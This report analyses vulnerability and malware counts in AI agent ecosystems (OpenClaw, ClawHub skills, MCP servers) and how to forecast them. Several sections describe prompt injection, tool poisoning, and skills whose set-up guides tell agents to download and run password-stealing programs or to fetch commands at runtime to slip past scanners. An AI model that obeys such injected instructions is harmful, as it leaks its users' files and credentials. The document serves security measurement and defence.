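The first advisory was published on 31 January 2026, 67 days after the first saved version of the code (25 November 2025) and just after large numbers of users arrived. The table lists the totals from Suwansathit and colleagues alongside two others. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) gives the number on the project's advisory page on 10 March. For *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues downloaded every advisory published up to 15 May.

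| Date in 2026 | Days since first commit | Total advisories | New per day since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 83 | 73 | 4.3 (since 31 January) |
| 28 February | 95 | 223 | 12.5 |
| 10 March | 105 | 255 | 3.2 |
| 15 April | 141 | 470 | 6.0 |
| 15 May | 171 | 602 | 4.4 |

Advisories appeared at an average of 5.4 a day from the start of March to mid-April, but the pace probably varied a lot within those weeks. Zhang and colleagues recovered the flawed code for 446 of their 602 advisories, 229 from before 1 April and 217 from later. If the other 156 were split in the same proportion, the total at the end of March was about 310. That would mean under three advisories a day for the rest of March and nearly 11 a day in the first half of April.

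### A straight line and a ceiling

The simplest forecast extends the average rate since 31 January, which was 5.7 advisories a day as of 15 May. That gives about 1,350 advisories by 23 September, while the latest rate, 4.4 a day, gives about 1,180. The alternative is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped with a ceiling, fitted here by least squares to the totals in the table above.

| Forecast made on | Method | Total by 15 May | Total by 23 September |
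|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Line | 810 | 1,810 |
| 15 April | Line | 660 | 1,480 |
| 15 April | Logistic | 490 | 490 |
| 15 May | Line | | 1,350 |
| 15 May | Logistic | | 640 |

The total on 15 May was 602 advisories. The linear forecast made on 15 April was 9% too high, and the one made on 28 February, after the busiest fortnight, was 34% too high. The logistic curve fitted on 15 April allowed for only about 20 more advisories, but 132 arrived in the next month. Without the 10 March figure, a logistic curve could have fitted the other three totals exactly, but its forecast would have been worse because its ceiling would have been 471, one more than the project had already published.

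On September 23, Segal and colleagues found 629 OpenClaw advisories in GitHub's reviewed database. That count is within 2% of the logistic forecast made in May and less than half the linear projection, which seems to reverse the earlier result.

The May logistic fits its own data poorly, though. It gives 121 advisories for 16 February, when there were 73, and 183 for the end of that month, when there were 223. Raising the ceiling from 640 to 800 increases the typical error only from about 30 advisories to 37, so the data to May fit the lower ceiling only slightly better. The 629 figure comes from a different list.

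### Why September's total looks so low

The project's own page lists whatever its maintainers publish, while the reviewed database includes only advisories that GitHub staff have checked and matched to a package and its affected versions. The two lists are therefore not interchangeable. Treating them as one would imply that the project added 27 advisories in the 131 days after 15 May, or about one every five days, after averaging more than four a day over the previous month.

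Flaws running out can't explain such a sudden drop. If only 27 had been left in mid-May and people were finding 4.4 a day, they would have found half of them in about four days. Nothing in the earlier record falls nearly that fast, and the same decline took years in OpenBSD. People also kept finding flaws. The security consultancy Trail of Bits confirmed 24 in an audit that OpenClaw described in September, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The audit alone produced 27 private advisories, as many as the whole apparent increase since May.

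There may be fewer serious flaws left to find. Trail of Bits rated two of the 24 flaws it found as high severity and none as critical. OpenClaw says automated checks now catch weak code before it is merged into the main version, which should also slow the arrival of new flaws.

Public attention to OpenClaw fell. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained about 6,600 GitHub stars a day in February and under 1,000 a day after 24 March. The number of new advisories fell much less, perhaps because a few dedicated finders matter more than broad public attention. AISLE, a security company that searches code with an AI system, says it became the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures while spending most of its time on other software. The count could therefore fall if AISLE stopped examining OpenClaw.

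The maintainers' rules for accepting reports matter at least as much. According to *State of the Claw*, AI Engineer's summary of a talk by OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, the project had received 1,142 reports, about 16.6 a day, and published roughly 469. The number published suggests the talk dates from about mid-April. The project had published 41% of the reports it received, or 6.8 advisories a day. If the share published fell to 27%, publication would slow to about 4.4 a day even if reports kept arriving at the same rate.

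OpenClaw rejected reports marked critical at a higher rate than less severe ones. It published 14 of the 109 critical reports and closed the other 95 as invalid. Some of those 95 described the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although the agent is designed to run them.

OpenClaw also seems to have begun asking more of people who report flaws. A short version of its security policy lists three exclusions. In a longer version, presumably the later one, the project asks for the exact file, function and lines, a working demonstration on current code, and proof that the flaw crosses one of the project's stated trust boundaries. OpenClaw blames the volume of AI-generated scanner findings for the stricter tone, and warns that it may close incomplete reports as invalid.

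Differences between the two lists probably account for much of the gap. Stricter rules and fewer people finding flaws could well have halved the rate after May, but they would have had to cut it by 95% to make the lists agree, and reviewed advisories for all projects roughly tripled that year.

Other OpenClaw counts differ by even more. The *ASTELD* paper reports that public trackers showed a little over 100 advisories in April, when the project's own page had about 470. CVE numbers were even scarcer in the early months. Gooding reports that VulnCheck found 170 advisories without one and offered to help number them, but a maintainer replied that advisories were fine for now. The highest recent figure is about 680 CVE entries, but that also covers companion products such as ClawHub and a Windows client. Duplicates can also inflate totals. GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* includes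 an entry later withdrawn as a copy of another.

GitHub's review delay explains little of the gap. Segal and colleagues found a mean wait of about 19 days between publication and review for the recent advisories in their comparison group. At 5.7 new advisories a day, about 110 would be waiting at any time, which would raise the count from 629 to only about 740. The count would also miss any advisories that GitHub never reviews, and nobody has published how many of those there are for OpenClaw. A September count from the project's own page would show how much of the slowdown is real. Until then, the only like-for-like test is the one from April to May, in which the straight-line forecast was more accurate.

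### New parts of the software enter the count

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw they affect, first for a February snapshot of 190 and again for the full set of 470.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Adapters for messaging apps | 35 | 119 |
| Filter for shell commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 |
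| Container used as a sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Installation of plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

In February the command filter had the most advisories. By April the gateway and the messaging adapters had each overtaken it, and together they accounted for 165 of the 280 new advisories. If the advisory count for every part had grown as slowly as the command filter's, the April total would have been about 320.

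A logistic curve has one fixed ceiling, so it can't represent people starting to look for flaws in code that nobody had examined. A forecaster could give each part of the software its own curve, but a logistic curve that starts at zero stays at zero, so the curves for the three parts with no advisories in February would stay at zero. Those three parts have added only six advisories since then, so most of the error would come from misjudging the parts that people were already searching.

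OpenClaw also gains new parts as developers connect it to more services. By April it had adapters for 15 messaging platforms, each with its own code for deciding whose messages to accept. Thirteen advisories describe essentially the same mistake in those adapters, which was to identify senders by names that other people could take. For example, if an owner allowed messages from "alice" on Nextcloud Talk, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" would get through. Telegram's adapter accepted usernames, which people can give up and strangers can then claim. The remedy was to check the permanent account number instead.

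Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. OpenClaw might then have had one advisory for this mistake, or none. The number of flaws per program therefore depends on how often its developers reimplement the same logic, which forecasters can't learn from a launch announcement.

### A false burst in the MCP records

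There is much less data on flaws in MCP servers than on flaws in OpenClaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE list for entries from January 2025 to February 2026 that mention MCP and found 119. Eleven were duplicates or had no valid content. In 72 of the remaining 108, "MCP" meant something else, such as chip packaging or an industrial controller. The study also excluded eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed. That left 24, so a forecast based on the keyword search alone would have started with a count about five times too high.

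The dates are even less reliable, because many source records give only a year, and the team's software turned each of these into 1 January. As a result, 14 of the 24 flaws are dated January 2025, only about a month after Anthropic released the protocol. Of the other ten, one is dated September 2025, two December 2025 and seven January 2026.

If the 2025 dates are accurate, people found many flaws at launch and then none for eight months. Rescorla's exponential model would fit that pattern well, with a ceiling of about 17 flaws, nearly all found at once. If the 14 flaws were actually found throughout 2025, the rate that year was about 1.4 a month. The seven found in January 2026 would then be a fivefold increase, so the same 24 records can support opposite forecasts.

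He and his colleagues warn about the artificial peak and label each date with its precision. But they treat the seven flaws of January 2026 as a real burst, even though any record dated only "2026" would also have been counted in that month. Only the coarse counts are safe to use, and 17 flaws in 2025 and seven in the first two months of 2026 are too little data to fit any curve with two or three constants.

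### Servers that disappear within days

Testing live servers avoids the gaps in the CVE list. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) first gathered addresses from 11 sources, such as package registries and internet scanners, and checked which ones answered as MCP servers. Four scans in July 2026 found 640. Padilla then ran automated attacks on 414 of them and confirmed promising results by hand, taking care not to read or keep anyone's data.

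One researcher found and reported 68 flaws in roughly ten weeks, about 16 for every 100 servers tested. That total is nearly three times the number He and colleagues could find in 14 months of CVE entries.

Only 19 of the 68 flaws were public when Padilla wrote. He was withholding the other 49 under a 90-day embargo that gives developers time to fix them, and a batch was due for release in October. A discovery curve drawn from public advisories would therefore jump in October for flaws found in the summer.

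Servers come and go quickly. On 21 July the scan confirmed 464, and three days later 193 of those (41.6%) no longer answered. Some were probably temporary test copies, or ran on a laptop that someone had closed. The rate of loss surely slows over time, because the short-lived servers disappear first. If it stayed constant, fewer than 1% would last a month. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous, only nine were missing from the second scan.

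Every discovery model assumes that people are searching one lasting product, and this turnover breaks that assumption. Counts may miss a flaw on a server that closes after two days, and they can include the same code twice if it reappears at a new address. Tracking the code instead of the address would fix much of this, but it requires knowing which code each server runs.

An internet survey in May 2026 found about 21,000 MCP servers, which would have more than 3,000 flaws if Padilla's rate of 16 per 100 applied to them all. That estimate is unreliable because Padilla's sample wasn't random and many servers may share a flaw. It also leaves out servers that run only on a user's own machine, which may be the majority. At most, the estimate shows that a few dozen CVE entries are a poor guide to how many flaws exist.

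### Ordinary errors with unusual access

Most of the flaws in these records would be familiar to anyone who secures websites. Among the 446 OpenClaw advisories with recoverable code, Zhang and colleagues found 77 cases of faulty permission checks, the largest group. Another 31 were path traversal, where a crafted file name reaches outside the intended folder, and 30 were command injection, where outside text becomes part of a system command. There were also 20 cases of server-side request forgery, where an attacker tricks a program into contacting an address the attacker can't reach directly.

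The MCP entries look similar. Command injection, path traversal and other ways of running an attacker's code make up 16 of the 24. Three of them were in Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. In one case, the server passed a tool's arguments straight to Git's command line, so a crafted argument could run other commands on the developer's computer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the danger comes from what agents can access. A missing check that might expose a calendar in a calendar program can give an attacker access to the shell, files and stored passwords in OpenClaw. Attackers also have more ways to get in, since the crafted argument for the Git server could come from a web page the model had just read.

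Standard tools can miss familiar kinds of flaw. Zhang and colleagues ran two standard code scanners on the 217 advisories published from 1 April, and together the scanners flagged the right file in 31% of cases. They then wrote new rules based only on earlier advisories. With these added, one scanner flagged the right file in 67% of cases and the other in 75%, about the same as on the advisories the rules came from. The kinds of flaw were therefore much more predictable than the number of flaws.

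The rules are generous because a warning anywhere in the right file counts as a hit. In OpenClaw's current code, only six of the 50 warnings the team checked by hand were real. If many finders adopted such rules, maintainers could get a surge of true reports, along with about seven false ones for each.

Padilla's automated results have a milder form of the same problem. His tests recorded 655 hits, counting each server once per category of weakness, nearly ten times the 68 he could report. Of the 655, 380 came from servers without OAuth, a standard login system, though some of those servers used passwords or keys instead. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers let anyone use their tools without credentials.

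Two of Padilla's categories exist only because a language model reads the text. Tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions aimed at the model, affected 47 servers. Another 22 could return text that redirects the agent. These 69 hits are about a tenth of the total, or a quarter excluding the login category.

### Most prompt injection goes uncounted

Prompt injection, the best-known weakness of agents, barely appears in these records. It is hostile text, for example in an email, that an agent follows as if its owner had written it. OpenClaw's policy puts it out of scope unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other boundary. If the owner has allowed the agent to read files and send mail, and a hostile email makes it forward a private file, each step counts as permitted under the policy.

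OpenClaw counts it as a flaw when its own code gives outside text too much authority. In one advisory, OpenClaw had copied Slack channel descriptions into the model's system prompt, so anyone able to edit a description could give the agent instructions. Another OpenClaw entry, in GitLab's database, lists the impact as prompt injection that may alter the agent's behaviour. Suwansathit and colleagues placed only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) in the category for text the model reads.

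The MCP studies leave out even more. He et al. treat prompt injection as separate from the software flaws they collected, and none of the flaw types they name covers it. Padilla tested whether a server could send harmful text but excluded attacks in which a poisoned document makes an agent misuse a benign server.

User complaints might fill the gap, but researchers usually sort them with the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which predates agents. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) applied it to 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and recorded 521 weaknesses of 59 types. The most common involved access control, leaked data, injection and unsafe execution. Akhond and colleagues added a second set of labels for the agent's part in these failures because the catalogue captured it poorly.

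Even a complete record of incidents would not clearly show how many flaws there are. OpenClaw's developers can fix the Slack case by moving the channel description out of the standing instructions. They have no equivalent fix for a language model that treats what an email says as true, so a model of flaw discovery could not subtract a flaw from the stock after each such report.

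## Harmful add-ons in agent stores since launch

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first known harmful skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026, four days before OpenClaw published its first security advisory. The store was open by 6 January, so attackers took about three weeks to list one, compared with years on npm. The *ASTELD* paper by Li and colleagues dates the store's debut to 29 January, but that was the day the project took the name OpenClaw, and harmful skills were already listed by then.

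In December 2025, before the store opened, researchers publicly demonstrated a skill that ran real ransomware, as Li and colleagues note in their study of the skill format.

### How fast ClawHub grew

The early February counts in this table come from the security company Koi (2026) and from Antiy, the mid-February count from Koi, and the later counts from Xiong and Zhang.

| Date in 2026 | Listings | Net gain per day since previous row |
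|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 2,857 | |
| 5 February | 3,498 | about 160 |
| 16 February | over 10,700 | about 650 |
| 20 March | 33,399 | about 710 |
| 22 June | 65,175 | about 350 |
| 14 July | 68,096 | about 130 |

A forecaster in late March who assumed that the store would keep growing at the same percentage rate as it had since mid-February would have predicted more than 900,000 listings by 22 June. One who assumed that it would keep gaining the same number of listings each day would have predicted about 100,000, which was still about 50% more than the actual number.

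Xiong and Zhang also sorted the June listings by month of creation. The number peaked at 26,229 in March, then fell to about 15,000 in April and to a fraction of the peak by May. These counts omit skills that disappeared before June, so they understate the earlier months. At least 2,368 of the skills listed in March were gone by June.

Some of the growth came from accounts that publish in bulk. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) found that 20 of the 15,427 developers on ClawHub in April had published 5,422 skills between them. One account had published 955 in three months, which Tencent thinks could only be done from templates.

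Downloads are concentrated too. The most popular 1% of listings had 21% of the 62 million downloads recorded by June, and the top 10% had 47%. The median skill had 515 downloads, which is surprisingly high for a store where most listings have no stars or comments. Many of those downloads probably came from scanners, mirrors and researchers copying the whole store.

### How the first campaign worked

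In January, an attacker could publish a skill on ClawHub without review, using only a GitHub account at least a week old.

Koi checked all 2,857 skills and found 341 harmful ones, 335 of them from a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. A typical ClawHavoc skill advertised something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Its instructions listed a helper program as a prerequisite. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open, and Mac users got a command to paste into their terminal. In both cases, users installed the malware themselves, and the skill contained only the text that persuaded them to do it.

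On Macs the malware was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month, so the campaign needed little money or expertise. Antiy found that the documentation was 500 to 700 lines long and probably written by AI. Antiy also suggests that technically skilled people were fooled because they were used to installing extra components to get AI tools working.

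The other six skills in Koi's audit used different methods. Two hid a back door in working code, and it opened when the user ran an ordinary search. Three relied on a fake login tool. The last posed as a weather assistant and sent out the file where OpenClaw stores its keys for paid AI services.

### The counts and what they were counted from

Several companies counted harmful skills on ClawHub within about two weeks. The antivirus company Bitdefender did so twice, in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* and *Technical Advisory*.

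| Source | Period in 2026 | Harmful skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender, first report | first week of February | not given | not given | about 17% |
| Bitdefender, advisory | early February | almost 900 | about 4,500 (implied) | nearly 20% |
| Antiy | up to 5 February | 1,184 | all uploads to date | about 25% (estimate) |
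| Koi | 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | 7.7% |

Antiy doesn't give a share. The 25% assumes that the store had removed only harmful skills by the time Antiy found 3,498 listings left.

Between Koi's two counts, the number of harmful skills rose by 142% and the number of listings by 275%. Attackers hadn't slowed down, but the harmful share fell by about a third because honest developers published even faster. The 7.7% probably overstates the share of the store that was harmful on 16 February, because Koi's 824 seems to include skills that ClawHub had already removed, while the 10,700 covers only skills that were in the store.

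Antiy's total of 1,184 predates Koi's 824, so the best-known totals (341, 824 and 1,184) do not show a steadily growing campaign. Antiy searched the store's history, including deleted skills, and may also have counted differently. It attributes 677 packages to the busiest account and 390 to the next, nearly double Bitdefender's 354 and 199. The two accounts may each have doubled their output within days, or the history may hold two copies or versions of many skills.

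Other researchers found far fewer malicious skills. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, listed 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, confirmed 76 (1.9%) in a sample of 3,984 from several stores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, checked what skills did as well as what they contained, and confirmed 157 (0.16%) out of 98,380 from two stores.

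Stricter definitions explain part of this range, but ClawHavoc could explain most of it. Without that campaign, Koi's audit would have found six harmful skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A team that scanned ClawHub just before the store removed the campaign's skills could therefore report a share fifty times as high as a team that used the same method just after.

### Twelve accounts

Antiy traced the 1,184 harmful packages it found to 12 accounts, and the top two published 90% of them. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks harmful packages, recorded 28 harmful skills from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Antiy and Bitdefender both attribute 354 skills from that second wave to one account. Without that account, a forecaster would have seen an increase only from 28 skills in the first wave to 32 in the second.

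The 1,184 harmful skills came from only 12 accounts. If each skill were an independent event, chance would be expected to move the total by about 34 either way, or 3%. But chance could easily change the number of accounts by three or four if the independent events were attackers' decisions to open them. Each account published between two and 677 packages, so, as on npm, knowing the number of attackers would be little help in predicting the number of packages. Bitdefender saw one account submit a new harmful skill every few minutes, which suggests automated uploads.

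Tencent describes all 12 accounts as compromised, but Antiy says attackers registered as developers themselves. Bitdefender counted 14 accounts and suspects that some were stolen. One dated from 2016 and had published harmless skills as well as harmful ones.

### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's maintainers announced on 3 February that they had removed the reported skills by hand. They also added a report button, and the store now hides any skill that more than two users report.

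The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal later that month. OpenClaw explains that VirusTotal first checks whether the skill exactly matches a known file. If it doesn't, a language model reads the whole skill and describes what it does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill or its verdict changes. OpenClaw warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet", especially against harmful requests written in plain English.

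*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) states that ClawHavoc got past the store's official vetting tools. The dates don't support this, because the main wave came before the VirusTotal scans began. The campaign is therefore evidence of what happens without scanning, and can't be used to measure how well the scanning works.

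By April the store was also scanning skills for suspicious code and for text meant to override an agent's instructions. Tencent thinks these checks can stop another campaign like ClawHavoc, and found that many of the cruder attacks had disappeared. But it also found a skill that passed every check and could give an outside server control of the user's computer. The skill fetched its harmful commands only when it ran, so the scanners couldn't detect them. Its script was called "poc", a common abbreviation for proof of concept, so the skill may have been a test.

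### Did attackers slow down?

The attacks continued. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new cases on 25 June, including two that stole data from Macs. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered research by the security company Acronis. Adding the 575 to the February totals could count some skills twice.

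The number of skills that the antivirus company ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). The final figure is about 0.3% of the 900,000 skills ESET examined in public repositories. Part of the rise may come from ESET scanning more skills as the stores grew.

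For ClawHub alone, the evidence doesn't show whether fewer harmful skills were arriving. Its automated review had labelled 206 skills malicious at the end of May, far fewer than Antiy had counted in February, but the May figure covers only skills that were still listed. Harmful skills could have kept arriving at the same rate and barely changed that figure if the store deleted them promptly.

How long harmful skills stayed on ClawHub is just as uncertain. Most of the January wave lasted only a few days because Koi exposed it almost immediately, but Antiy found 60 of the skills still available on 5 February. Daily scanning has probably led to faster removal of skills containing known malware, but skills like the one Tencent found could last much longer.

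Xiong and Zhang's snapshots are weak evidence that the store catches bad skills early. Among skills listed on 22 June, 3.3% of those created after the March snapshot were gone three weeks later, compared with 1.5% of older ones. However, developers also delete their own failed experiments, which could explain the difference.

### Testing the scanners

Xiong and Zhang tested the three scanners whose results appeared on ClawHub's listings in June: a language model, a pattern-matcher and VirusTotal. All three had returned verdicts on 61,990 skills, and those verdicts differed for 23,702 (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

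To find out which scanner was right, the team needed skills whose exact files it could still read, so it kept the 276 whose latest version matched a copy saved in March. From these it drew 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged each skill separately without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a closer look by a person, which is a much looser standard than being malicious.

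The table shows the results, weighted to represent all 276 skills. Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a closer look that the scanner flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other skills it flagged.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |
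| Pattern-matcher | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |

Among the skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers would still have flagged 24%.

Errors this large make it hard to work backwards from a scanner's count to the true number. If p is the true share of skills that deserve a flag, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate, the scanner will flag a share of

flagged share = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

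p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the language model flags 2,000 skills in a store of 10,000. With the rates in the table, p is 3%, so about 300 skills deserve a closer look. But the audit was small, and its 95% range for the false-alarm rate runs from 13.3% to 23.9%. At the lower end, the estimate rises to about 1,400 skills. At the upper end, false alarms alone would produce more than 2,000 flags, so there might be no bad skills.

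The rates can't be applied to the whole of ClawHub either. VirusTotal flagged 4,853 listings there, under 8% of those it covered. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, it would have flagged more than 9,500 even if every skill had been harmless. The 276 skills in the audit must therefore differ from the rest of the store, perhaps because they were all old and hadn't changed since March.

Hossain and colleagues found that existing detectors missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose threat lay in written instructions or in how several parts worked together. If ClawHub's review missed the same share of all malicious skills, the 206 it labeled malicious would be part of a total of almost 1,900, or nearly 3% of the store. This is a worst case, since it applies the poorest result to every kind of attack.

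Attackers are also learning what reviewers look at. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Its earlier *From Automation to Infection* (2026), which described hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills at the start of February, was among the first reports of the problem.

### Two hours on one store, three weeks on another

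In July 2026 one attacker used the same kind of password-stealing malware on two stores, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied Paperclip, a popular open-source AI tool, and its bundled skills. The copies appeared on Vercel's skills.sh catalogue on 5 July.

At first the skills were harmless, and they gained installs. On 11 July the attacker changed a set-up guide that the skills referred to, so that it instructed agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and cloud credentials. An agent would open the guide only if it needed to install Paperclip, and the skills' main files still looked normal.

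Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. The skills had been harmful for 22 days and had been on the store's list of trending skills for part of that time.

The attacker also uploaded two packages containing a similar program to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second in under an hour. The skills lasted more than 250 times as long as either package. PyPI has had years to attract people who scan new uploads, and the packages contained the malware itself, whereas the skills only had instructions for the agent to download it. One attacker's experience may not be typical, but it suggests that removal times from npm or PyPI would be far too optimistic as estimates for a skill store.

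### Harmful MCP servers

The first widely reported harmful MCP server appeared in September 2025, about ten months after Anthropic released the protocol. It was an npm package called postmark-mcp, which imitated a server for the email service Postmark. Its publisher released 15 harmless versions, then added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

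MCP servers have no central store, so harmful ones are usually recorded as npm or PyPI packages. Anyone plotting a separate curve for MCP has to pick these out by hand, and the result would depend on which packages they recognised as servers.

### Installs and victims

The Paperclip copies had more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August, but far fewer people may have installed them. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so most users had apparently installed the whole set at once. If that continued, the 1.7 million installs represent about 280,000 installs of the set. That figure could still count some people several times and include automated systems that reinstall their tools for every job.

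Some of those installs also came before the skills turned harmful. Later users were at risk only if their agent opened the set-up guide and followed it. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

Download counts can also be faked. According to Tencent, the security company Silverfort found in March that anyone could raise a ClawHub skill's download count without logging in, and used this flaw to push its own test skill to the top of the rankings. An attacker could gain real users this way, because agents that choose their own skills tend to prefer popular ones.

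Tencent reports 247,693 "confirmed" installs for ClawHavoc, or about 209 for each of Antiy's 1,184 packages. The 60 skills that Antiy found still available had 14,285 downloads, a similar average of 238 each, so Tencent's total looks like a sum of download counts. Most people who downloaded a ClawHavoc skill would still have had to run the fake helper program before they lost anything. Tencent also says the campaign stole $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but gives no source for that figure or the install count.

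## From flaws and harmful add-ons to expected harm

Researchers have counted flaws and harmful add-ons far more often than they have measured losses, so anyone estimating expected harm has to work from the counts. A rare exception is Tencent's estimate that harmful add-ons in ClawHavoc cost users of an agent store $2.3 million, for which it gives no source. The first step in estimating harm from flaws is to discount their number, because attackers never seem to use the large majority of them.

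### How few flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared between January and June 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVE entries published in those months, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Many of the 495 flaws had been public for a year or more, though, so the percentage is not the share of newly published flaws that were attacked.

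The estimated share of flaws that attackers exploit can halve depending on which flaws are counted. In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, equal to about 1.8% of that year's CVE total. Only 422 of them were also disclosed that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, so attackers had exploited roughly 0.9% of the year's new flaws. The security company Trend Micro (2026) cites an estimate from FIRST that about 5% of all published flaws are ever attacked. This estimate is not limited to attacks within a single year, and FIRST may also accept weaker evidence of an attack.

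The share of flaws that are exploited also varies enormously between products. Trend Micro puts it at about 0.02% for the Linux kernel, or one of roughly 5,800 CVE entries. That looks too low, because KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found nine kernel flaws among those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed as exploited in 2026 alone. Even nine would be only 0.16%. Content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of VulnCheck's 495.

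Applying the 1.4% average to OpenClaw's 602 advisories would give about eight exploited flaws. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products of all kinds, including OpenClaw, but doesn't say how many were in OpenClaw.

Attackers have so far been no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. VulnCheck checked 1,061 flaws found with AI against its list of exploited flaws and found 14 matches (1.3%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 50% higher or lower. Most of these flaws are also recent, so attackers have had little time to exploit them.

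None of these shares covers harmful add-ons, which mostly have no CVE numbers.

### Attacks are growing more slowly than disclosures

CISA has kept a public catalogue of exploited flaws since November 2021. The yearly totals below come from the monthly counts in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month*, except the 2026 total, which is KBY Technologies' count.

| Year | Flaws added to CISA's catalogue |
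|---|---|
| 2021 (November and December) | 311 |
| 2022 | 555 |
| 2023 | 187 |
| 2024 | 186 |
| 2025 | 245 |
| 2026, to 27 November | 324 |

The first two totals are a poor measure of attacks in those years. CISA added 291 flaws in the catalogue's first month and 226 in March 2022, presumably to record attacks from earlier years.

Greig reported that Google's shorter list had 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to 18, or 67%. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's growth figure as almost 100%, probably because Google compared the same eight months of each year.

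Disclosures grew much faster in each comparison below. The second row comes from *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), published by Cisco's research group Talos. The third combines Epoch AI's CVE totals with KBY Technologies' count, which stops three days before the end of November.

| Comparison | Growth in disclosures | Growth in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 (VulnCheck) | 45% | 10% |
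| January to September, 2026 with 2025 (Rosendahl) | 105% | 37% |
| May to November, 2026 with 2025 | 225% | 63% |

In percentage terms, exploited flaws grew between a fifth and just over a third as fast as disclosures. Forecasting exploited flaws as a fixed share of disclosures would therefore have predicted too many.

Attackers may still catch up. A flaw joins these lists only after someone sees an attack, so many of the flaws disclosed in the autumn could still appear. CISA's additions were close to the previous year's through July (172 against 152), but about twice the previous year's from August to 27 November (152 against 72). Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's 2026 total in mid-November as 1,363, which would mean it added 868 flaws in four and a half months, more than twice the pace of the first half. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with CISA's and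 others, had only 674 flaws by the end of August. Either attacks surged in the autumn or the 1,363 figure is a count of something else.

VulnCheck also has a measure that partly avoids the delay. It counts only flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, so recent flaws get as much time as older ones. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 and 194 it gives for 2024 and 2025. That suggests attackers were not using new flaws more often, at least until June.

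One reason, according to Talos, is that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they reuse the same ones against many organisations (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Dontje (2026) reports in *There's only so much code* that attackers had used just three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. But because attackers reuse flaws, the number of victims can multiply while the number of distinct flaws stays the same.

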